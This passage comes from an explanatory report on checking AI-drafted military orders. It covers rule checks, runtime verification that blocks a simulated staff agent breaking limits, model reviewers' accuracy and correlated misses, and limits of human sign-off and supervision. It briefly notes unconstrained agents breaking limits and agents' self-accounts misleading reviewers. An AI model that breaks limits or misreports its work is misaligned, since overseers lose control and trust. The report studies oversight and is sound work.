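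The annotations can be sensitive, since a list of sources for 600 claims could reveal a lot about how a force gathers intelligence. Directive 206 requires analysts to modify or remove sourcing in less classified copies where necessary. If a division did the same with its orders, a battalion might receive the arrival time without the calculation behind it. The battalion commander would then have to work out the time or phone the division and ask.

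## How much of the checking can software and other AI models do?

If an order records how an agent worked out each arrival time, a program can repeat the calculation before any officer reads the order. Ordinary software can also compare the names in a draft with those in the higher headquarters' order and stop any draft that breaks a fixed limit. A second AI model can then check that the whole order makes sense and is consistent.

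### Fixed rules and the Fort Polk errors

A fixed rule compares a claim with a list, a map or a formula and always gives the same answer for the same input. Armies have relied on such rules for decades. A 1995 article from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center, a US joint-service office, describes artillery software that automatically checked reported targets against the commander's list of the most valuable ones.

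Rules could have caught at least some errors of every type that the section chiefs found at Fort Polk:

| Error | Rule that could catch it | What would still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit designation | Look up each unit in the list of units taking part | A real unit with another unit's task |
| Inverted phase lines | Compare their sequence in the text with the digital map | A line in the wrong place on the map |
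| Invented control measure | Look up each name in the higher order and the brigade's own overlay | A real control measure with the wrong purpose |
| Travel time off by 30 to 60 minutes | Recalculate it from distance, speed and column length | A speed that is wrong for the road |

Invented names are the easiest errors to catch. The rule that checks names has to include the brigade's own overlay, because brigades also create control measures, and each new one would otherwise raise a false alarm. The travel-time rule would also catch the missing 15 minutes in the river-crossing order. The same program could check a fuel request by multiplying each vehicle's fuel consumption by its planned distance.

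Software needs several rules to check grid references. Modern War Institute's *Torrence Coalition Fires Quick Reference* (2025) is a checklist for passing Polish and British artillery data to American software. It tells operators to stop and convert any reference that uses a national grid, then verify two points against a paper map. Software can test a reference's format and confirm that the point lies inside the division's area. But a reference with two digits swapped may still be a valid point a few kilometers away, and a rule can catch that error only if it has the correct location to compare.

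If rules could settle half of the 600 claims in the order, the six reviewers could check twice as large a share of the other 300.

A rule also depends on an up-to-date reference document. If the corps replaces its order overnight but the division's register still lists the old one as current, a program will approve a boundary that no longer exists. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested a similar problem with internet technical standards. The researchers asked four AI models to review answers that cited a replaced standard, and gave the models the dates and summaries of both the old standard and the new one. In 24 cases, the register of replacements lacked the relevant entry, so a lookup would have caught none of those errors.

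Without the register, the models caught between 13 and 23 of the 24. When they also saw the incomplete register, they caught between 0 and 9. When warned that the register might be incomplete, three of the models caught most of the ones they had lost, but false alarms rose too. A staff should therefore have the model compare the two orders before it sees the lookup result.

Looking up every name in a draft will not reveal what the draft leaves out. In *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026), 20 models wrote mission analyses for ten fictional crises, and another model marked them against 1,257 requirements written by planning experts. An automatic sorting of the unmet requirements found that the point was missing altogether in 60 percent of cases and wrong or unsupported in only about 2 percent, with 28 percent left unclassified. In one case, the source documents named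 seven partner governments, but the brief mentioned only "willing regional partners".

A program with the list of seven could catch that omission, but not a missing conclusion that nobody has listed.

### Limits that a program can enforce

A constraint check blocks a product or action that breaks a formal limit. For example, it could block an order that lets one battalion fire into an area while another is moving through it.

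*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) describes such checks, built for simulated staff agents that evacuate casualties and move supplies. In the main example, an agent obtains protective medical marking for an aircraft, plans a route across the front line and adds ammunition to the cargo list. Each step is acceptable alone, but an aircraft carrying ammunition loses its medical protection. The checking program keeps track of all the steps and blocks the crossing.

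In simulated missions, a planning agent that was not given the limits broke them most of the time without the program and never with it. About four in five of the blocked missions still reached an acceptable outcome. So the program can enforce the limits it has, but somebody still has to choose the right ones. For instance, it checks free text for forbidden cargo using a fixed list of words, so it could miss an unlisted one.

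A program can check whether a plan stays within a boundary or meets a deadline using facts it already has, but a commander's aim is much harder to express as a limit. If the commander wants the division to cross the river in good enough shape to continue the attack before enemy reserves arrive, the program needs a number for "good enough shape" and a forecast of what the enemy will do. The staff could substitute a measurable target, such as two battalions across by 0600, but a plan could meet it and leave both battalions too weak to continue the attack.

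Richard and colleagues make the general point that a mission goal stated in ordinary language is less specific than a property a program can prove. They recommend using formal checks for the outer limits of what an agent may do.

The system cannot express the medical requirement that a casualty reach a surgical facility, because that depends on future events. Instead, it requires an aircraft for an urgent casualty to launch within an hour. Read literally, this rule would block a launch after 61 minutes, when the casualty needs the aircraft even more. A headquarters that uses such checks therefore needs someone with the authority to override them.

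### How many errors do model reviewers find?

An AI model can notice that an order sends a battalion north while an annex sends it south, even if nobody has written a rule to check for that conflict. Much of the evidence on how well models do this comes from tests on scientific papers. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 60 published papers. The checker flagged 316 possible mistakes, and human researchers confirmed 263, or 83 percent. In a separate test, the checker found 60 percent of 90 planted mistakes.

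Results were better in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026), where the best system caught 72 percent of planted errors and six models together caught 83 percent. The best system used GPT-5.5 to review one passage at a time while keeping notes on the rest of the paper. When the same model read each paper in a single pass, it caught only 60 percent. People who used a public version of the system complained mostly about false alarms and trivial comments.

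False alarms were a bigger problem for older models. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (He, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared how well models and people find errors in financial documents. GPT-4o, from 2024, found a larger share of the errors than the human reviewers did, but more than half of its flags counted as wrong, compared with about one in six of the reviewers' flags.

If a model reviewer did as well on the 600-claim order as the 2025 checker did on papers, it would find about seven of the 12 errors and raise about nine flags, one or two of them false. An officer could trace all nine flags in under half an hour and, with the usual 80 percent chance of noticing each error, would confirm about 5.8 errors. In the earlier example, six officers who each spread an hour evenly over the order caught 1.9 errors.

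The model would probably do worse on a real order. A reviewer can often find a paper's mistakes by reading the paper, but a wrong vehicle count looks fine without the battalion's report to check it against. Still, even a model that found a third as many errors would match the six officers, which is a strong argument for using one.

Models can also mark staff work against a checklist. In *MA-Bench*, four qualified military planners graded a sample of the work that a model had marked. The model's marks agreed with the majority of planners 78 percent of the time, and with individual planners about as well as the planners agreed with one another. Agreement with the majority fell to 64 percent on the most harmful mistakes, partly because of confusing wording. This kind of marking is useful for comparing agents, but it relied on a separate checklist that experts had written for each crisis, and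 a headquarters in combat has no such list for its next operation. Scale AI, which produced most of the benchmark, also helped build Thunderforge.

### The wording of the marking guide

A model reviewer needs instructions on what counts as an error, and rewording those instructions slightly can change its verdicts. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, asked models to judge whether agents had followed a safety policy, then reworded the policy without changing its meaning. Up to 9.1 percent of verdicts changed, beyond the variation between identical runs. Moving the exceptions to the front of the policy had the largest effect for three of the four smaller models. Between 18 and 43 percent of the changed verdicts were on clear cases.

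A larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed no more verdicts after rewording than between identical runs, so better models may largely solve this problem. But models can also keep the same verdict when the meaning does change. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for marking answers to health questions. Every verdict should have reversed, but only 17 percent did for one set of answers and 32 percent for another.

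A staff can test for both problems on old orders. It could ask the model to "flag every unsupported travel time, except for administrative moves", then put the exception first and see whether the flags change. It could also ask for the supported travel times, which should produce the opposite list.

### Do people and models do better together?

People and models often make different mistakes, so in principle they should do better together. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, including whether an agent's plan was unsafe. Panels of three people were right 62.5 percent of the time, and an AI model was right 65.3 percent of the time. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78 percent.

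None of the methods the researchers tried came close to that. They tested 260 combinations of data and confidence measures, with several ways of choosing between the human and AI answers. Even the best method for each combination did slightly worse, on average, than the better of the human or the AI alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), combining the answers added only 0.4 percentage points to the AI's 68.9 percent.

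AI help didn't solve the problem either. In Shi and colleagues' study, unassisted panels were right on 37 percent of the questions that one model got wrong, while panels that saw that model's three best answers were right on only 21 percent. This fits the earlier evidence that people should form their own view before seeing the AI's, though the comparison doesn't prove that the help caused the lower score.

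*Confirmation bias* (2025) summarizes a review of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. They did better together when the people were more accurate than the AI to begin with, as a bridging expert might be on bridge timings.

The staff can combine the possible errors that an officer and an AI model find in an order more easily than it can reconcile their opinions. If the officer flags one travel time and the model flags another, the staff can check both on a map. If the officer and the model disagree about whether the enemy will defend the far bank, there may be no source that settles the question, and the staff has to decide which to believe.

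### When two approvals are worth less than two

A headquarters might have one model check another's work and treat their agreement as strong evidence. How strong it is depends on whether the models miss the same errors. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

chance that both miss an error = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

The value of r is 0 when reviewers are independent and 1 when they miss exactly the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) measured r among models that had to pick the better of two answers. It averaged 0.21 among ten reviewers made from five small open models, and 0.56 among GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Shi and colleagues found an r of 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between two leading models.

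Suppose two reviewers each miss 30 percent of an order's 12 errors. One reviewer alone would leave 3.6, and the table shows how many would remain after both had checked the order.

| Correlation between the reviewers | Chance that both miss an error | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.21 (small open models) | 13% | 1.6 |
| 0.41 (people and a model) | 18% | 2.1 |
| 0.56 (GPT, Claude and Grok) | 21% | 2.5 |
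| 1 (identical misses) | 30% | 3.6 |

An independent second reviewer would remove 2.5 more errors, but one with a correlation of 0.56 with the first would remove only 1.1. Two approvals with that correlation count as about 1.3 independent ones under Hossain and colleagues' formula. The correlations come from other tasks, so the figures for an order could be higher or lower.

The three leading models were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent reviewers would. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors were more correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues, however, found that leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company, so changing supplier may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs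 as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of model built to make decisions.

A second review by a different model can still be worth trying. Song (2026, *When Does a Second Model Help?*) planted 150 errors in code and documents written by one model. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 43 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model found 57 percent. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the different model, which may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also could not verify all the records of the same-model reviews.

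Tests that use planted errors may overstate how well a model reviews work. When an agent drafts an order, the remaining errors are ones the drafting model missed, and a similar model is likely to miss them too. Epoch also found that models preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason for caution, although *MA-Bench* found almost no such bias when models marked against a detailed checklist. A drafting agent's account of its own work can also mislead a model reviewer.

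Richard and colleagues consider model reviewers better suited to exploration and triage than to certification. A headquarters that follows this advice would use a model's flags to decide what officers check first, but would not treat the absence of a flag as approval.

### What is left for people

At Fort Polk, AI tools quickly pulled tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order. But according to the captains' article for Modern War Institute, people still had to validate the essential tasks, judge the assumptions and assess the risks.

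Tests of newer models show a similar division. In *MA-Bench*, the models met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, but only 33 percent of those they had to infer. They did worst at identifying what the commander needed to know before deciding. In *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test on military rules and doctrine, models were better at recognizing facts and stated limits than at weighing competing values or judging whether force was proportionate.

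Models can still help people check staff work by generating questions. The brigade's executive officer at Fort Polk had an AI tool write questions for a staff meeting, including what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early, and the staff had to come up with the answers.

In the river crossing, a program can recalculate the travel time, and a model can flag that no report supports the speed. Somebody still has to find out whether refugees are blocking the road tonight. Once the staff knows that the last vehicle arrives at 0345, the commander has to decide whether to keep the bridge in place for another 15 minutes within range of enemy artillery. If a neighboring division captures an intact bridge at midnight, the commander has to ask whether the crossing is still worth the risk, even though every figure in the order may be correct.

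## Does a human signature make an agent's plan safe to act on?

Somebody signs the order when the checking is finished or time runs out, and subordinate units then act on it. Officials, officers and researchers disagree about how much assurance that signature gives when an agent has written most of the document.

### Three views of final approval

Officials present the human decision as the main protection. When the Department of War announced Agent Network, which turns intelligence into options for commanders, the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system kept "human judgment at the center of every targeting decision". That doesn't establish how good the judgment is, and the department doesn't appear to have published how long commanders consider an option or how often they turn one down. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations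 of its priority AI projects, which include Agent Network.

In an article for the Modern War Institute, the Fort Polk captains argue that a brigade should have named validators and version control before it uses AI. A movement planner who answers for every movement table will learn where the agent tends to go wrong. Each product also needs a second named officer to cover for the first when he or she is asleep.

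Version control matters because a signature applies only to the version that was signed. Suppose a chief signs the movement annex at 2200, and at 2215 an agent updates it with a new bridge time, so that her signature is now on a version she has never seen. Software could cancel the signature whenever an annex changes, but each cancellation would add another item to her review queue.

The captains credit "training and discipline, not luck" for the errors their section chiefs caught. They may be right, but nobody counted the errors the chiefs missed.

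In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain*, Davidovic (2026), a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues that human judgement counts only if it helps to explain the outcome. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. An agent that combines battlefield data chooses which sensor to consult and which of two conflicting reports to believe. It also breaks the commander's goal into smaller ones and interprets the rule on when to ask a human. By the time someone approves the result, the agent has made most of the choices that explain it.

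Davidovic compares the approver to a prosecutor. A police officer tells the prosecutor that a suspect was near the scene of a murder and owns the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the papers, but an innocent person is charged because of what the officer left out. Davidovic concludes that final sign-off on such an agent's work is "little more than window-dressing". She considers the reply that people could monitor the agent as it works, but thinks they could keep up only with another agent's help.

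A strike in Iran shows how this can happen even without an agent's interpretation. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a missile attack on a school near a military base that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. AI's role is disputed. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that the Maven targeting system relied on old information, because the school had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound until 2016 at the latest. If he is right, an approver could have looked carefully at the target on the screen and still approved it, because the warning sign was the age of the source.

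Davidovic's argument is conceptual, and she did not measure how well anyone reviews an agent's work. Her comparison also suggests a partial remedy. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and analysts could similarly check some of what an agent discards. If the British Army's Asgard system discarded 980 images, 30 of them wrongly, an analyst who checked 50 of the discards at random would have about an 80 percent chance of finding at least one error. If only one image was wrongly discarded, the chance would be 5 percent.

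She also limits her claim to agents that combine data or manage battles in lethal settings, and accepts that people can control some other agents, so she disagrees with the captains less than it seems. At Fort Polk, people chose the course of action at the map and AI mostly put it into the right format, so the plan came from human judgement. But AI also extracted tasks from the division's order. If it had missed one, the officer who signed the brigade's order would have been in the prosecutor's position.

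### What effective supervision requires

Testers could in principle settle part of this dispute by measuring whether people can control an agent. In an August 2026 review, Richard and colleagues examined 240 documented practices for testing military and other systems and identified eight assumptions behind them. One is supervisability, the assumption that a human operator can act as a control on the system. It requires the operator to understand the system accurately, know what it is doing, and have the authority and time to prevent unacceptable behavior. A chief who has the authority to approve 600 claims but only an hour to do it doesn't have enough time to meet this requirement.

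Richard and colleagues did not assess supervisability, for two reasons. First, it depends on the person and the system together, so measuring it takes experiments on people, and the testing practices they collected did not include methods for such experiments. Second, testers need to know how often an agent is right before they can say that an officer trusts it too much, and that rate changes when the agent changes.

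They call this the largest gap in the field. They argue that until testers have criteria for adequate supervision, a promise of human oversight shows only that an operator is present, not that the operator is overseeing the agent. Their review relies on public documents, mostly from the US, Britain and NATO, so classified programs may have done more.

They do recommend measuring how often operators reject recommendations and recording why. The reasons matter because a high approval rate can result from approval fatigue rather than a good agent. Suppose officers reject 20 of an agent's 1,000 recommendations. If they give "ignored column length" as the reason for 15 of the rejections, the staff knows what to fix. If they give "no time to check" for 15, the staff knows the reviewers have too much work. Neither record shows how many of the other 980 recommendations were wrong.

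### Responsibility and the right to refuse

A signature has value even when the signer finds no errors, because it makes a person answerable for the order. Nichols wants commanders to treat agents as subordinates, but notes that an agent cannot answer for what it does, so the commander must take responsibility for every risk. The Fort Polk captains' staff did not let AI accept risk, authorize fires or sign orders, reasoning that an officer is commissioned to do these things whether or not a regulation reserves them for people.

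Requiring a signature also gives someone the authority to refuse. A commander can reject a plan that he thinks will lead to too many deaths, even if all its figures are correct. This authority is weaker when refusing is impractical. An officer will probably sign if she knows that three battalions will otherwise have no orders at midnight.

The main objection is that a signature can put the blame on someone who had no time to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the commander gives the reviewers an hour, they trace 120 of an order's 600 claims, and their chief signs. If an error in one of the other 480 sends a battalion into the wrong area, the chief's signature may lead investigators to blame her, even though the commander set the time limit and punishing her will not give the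 next chief more time.

A staff could reduce this problem by letting people sign only for what they checked. The chief could certify that reviewers traced all 60 high-consequence claims and 60 others, and that nobody traced the remaining 480. The commander would then accept the risk by signing, extend the review or ask for a shorter order. This makes the commander, who controls the time available for review, responsible for the decision. Some officers might protect themselves by listing claims as untraced when they could have checked them, so the commander should also ask how they spent the hour.

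### What the rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The directive covers weapon systems, so it does not apply to an agent that only drafts a movement table.

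The policy may be about to change. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum that gave the Pentagon until September 3 to update the directive, and it is not publicly clear whether a new version exists. Kane and Chaudhry write that the memorandum makes the reliability and control of AI one of its four pillars, but assigns no office or funding to it. The memorandum also requires the Pentagon to deploy new models within about a month, which leaves a named validator little time to learn what a new model gets wrong.

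Congress is considering its own rules in the fiscal year 2027 defense bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would essentially ban the use of AI to apply lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). The Arms Control Association lists more specific requirements. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and the system must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets.

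The draft would also create a central record of failures and near misses, which could help reviewers learn what others have overlooked. It would have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

Most staff work would probably fall outside the Senate's rules on human responsibility. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026) covers any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon operates, but it protects human responsibility only for the use of force, which it defines as kinetic force against a target. A plan with the wrong time for a bridge can get soldiers killed without meeting that definition. The Senate Armed Services Committee took substantial parts of its text on human responsibility from a bill by Senator Mark Kelly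 and a House colleague. The committee's draft also tells the Pentagon to prepare to use agents "at scale and speed", according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026).

A House proposal is more relevant to staff work. It would require guidelines for AI that supports or influences decisions about using force, including AI for operational planning, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports. That could cover an agent that proposes courses of action. However, the House draft did not strengthen the requirements for human oversight of weapons, according to *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons* by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

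None of this was law by mid-October. In *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, Cooper and Burke (2026) report that the full House had passed its bill, but only the committee had approved the Senate's.

Outside the United States, governments are negotiating a text on lethal autonomous weapons under a United Nations weapons convention. Davidovic quotes the December 2025 draft, under which "context-appropriate human judgment and control is needed" to comply with international law. The draft concerns weapons rather than orders.

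None of these policies and proposals appears to set a minimum review time or limit how much an agent may produce. A single number would be hard to defend, because a crew under missile attack has seconds and a campaign planner has weeks. But the word "appropriate" gives a chief with one hour to check 600 claims no grounds for demanding a second hour. Headquarters could set their own numbers in their standing procedures. The Fort Polk captains want units to write their limits on AI into those procedures before they have to apply them under operational pressure.

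### Limiting output

Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that keeps reassigning units as their status changes. The number of items each officer has to monitor depends on how fast the system produces them, not on how many officers the staff has. If the system's output were capped, the number would depend on the size of the staff instead.

In the earlier queue example, capping changes at four an hour instead of five cuts the average time to clear one from an hour to 30 minutes. The changes that go through reach the battalions sooner, which helps against a fast enemy, but the headquarters has to hold other changes back. It would have to rank changes by urgency, and the commander would need to be able to lift the cap when something unexpected happens. The cap should also count claims, since one "change" can contain 20 new times.

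For a full order, the staff could cap only the number of high-consequence claims. Six reviewers can check 60 of these twice in an hour, which leaves an average of 0.05 errors. If the agent produces 90, the reviewers can check only 30 twice and the rest once in that time. This leaves an average of about 0.26 errors, more than five times as many.

### Minimum review times

A time floor would stop a headquarters from issuing certain products, such as boundaries and no-strike lists, until reviewers have had them for a set time. If an agent drafts in 20 minutes what used to take three hours, an order with a one-hour floor still goes out 100 minutes earlier than before. But an enemy with similar agents and no floor would be an hour faster.

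Whether the hour is worth it depends on how much harm an error would do and how much the delay would help the enemy. Suppose the hour lets six reviewers check the 60 high-consequence claims twice, which cuts the expected errors from 1.2 to 0.05, and that no later check would catch the rest. The probabilities in the first column are invented:

| Chance that one such error ruins the crossing | Chance of ruin without the review | Chance of ruin with it | The hour is worth it if the delay adds less than |
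|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 0.05% | about 1 percentage point |
| 10% | 11% | 0.5% | about 11 points |
| 25% | 26% | 1% | about 25 points |

If enemy reserves are close and an hour's delay makes failure 5 points more likely, the commander should wait in the second and third cases but not in the first. He will rarely know these probabilities, but he can judge whether his situation is closer to the first case or the last.

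A minimum review time needs an exception for emergencies, or units under attack will wait for paperwork. If the commander has to sign each exception, the staff can count how often he waives the minimum. If he waives it every night, it protects nobody. Even when he enforces it, the minimum only gives reviewers time, which a tired officer may not use well.

### Certifying reviewers

The captains want military schools to teach officers how to validate AI output and recognize its typical failures. An armed force could go further and require reviewers to pass a test with planted errors in their own field before they sign for that kind of product.

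Requiring certified reviewers can slow review during the fighting, even though certification takes place beforehand, because too few reviewers may be qualified. Checking 60 claims twice, at three minutes per check, takes six hours of work, which six reviewers can finish in one hour. If only two of them are qualified, the job takes three hours. If a qualified officer makes only one of the two checks on each claim, it takes an hour and a half.

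A certificate can also go out of date quickly. A model's abilities can be uneven. Nichols cites Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which completed a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A reviewer who has learned one model's weak points may look in the wrong places when the next model arrives a month later. Short retests after each major update would help, though they would take reviewers away from their work.

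### Restricting what agents may draft

A headquarters could also reserve some work for people, as the captains' staff did when it built its courses of action by hand.

This restriction probably slows planning the most. Under the Army's rule of thumb, a division with 24 hours to plan spends 3.6 to 4.8 hours developing courses of action, and an agent could save most of that time. The staff would lose some of the saving during review, because officers who build a plan themselves notice more quickly when the written order departs from it.

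Restrictions are hardest to apply where Davidovic thinks they matter most. The staff at Fort Polk, for instance, used AI to process more drone reports than they could easily have read. Davidovic considers it unrealistic to ban agents from such work. She recommends better testing, limits on how far removed human judgement may be from the outcome, and safeguards that don't rely on a language model to interpret them. For example, ordinary software could send every report that mentions a hospital to an analyst, regardless of the agent's assessment.

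### An enemy who checks less

All four remedies are harder to accept because the enemy doesn't have to follow them. The captains warn that the speed advantage they saw at Fort Polk will disappear if Russian or Chinese staffs adopt AI faster or more effectively. They still expect "relative governance discipline" to matter more than the speed of adoption, because speed without it "produces faster confusion, not better plans". Kane and Chaudhry add that people learn to distrust a model and stop using it when nobody has worked out where it fails, so a force that skips testing may lose the speed it hoped to gain.

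These arguments are plausible, but an enemy that tolerates more errors could still win by reaching the river first. No published exercise appears to have compared brigades that use time floors and output caps with brigades that issue orders as fast as their agents can write them. The Army could run that comparison at Fort Polk. Observers would record how early each order reached the battalions, how many errors it contained, and how many units missed a linkup or fired on their own side.
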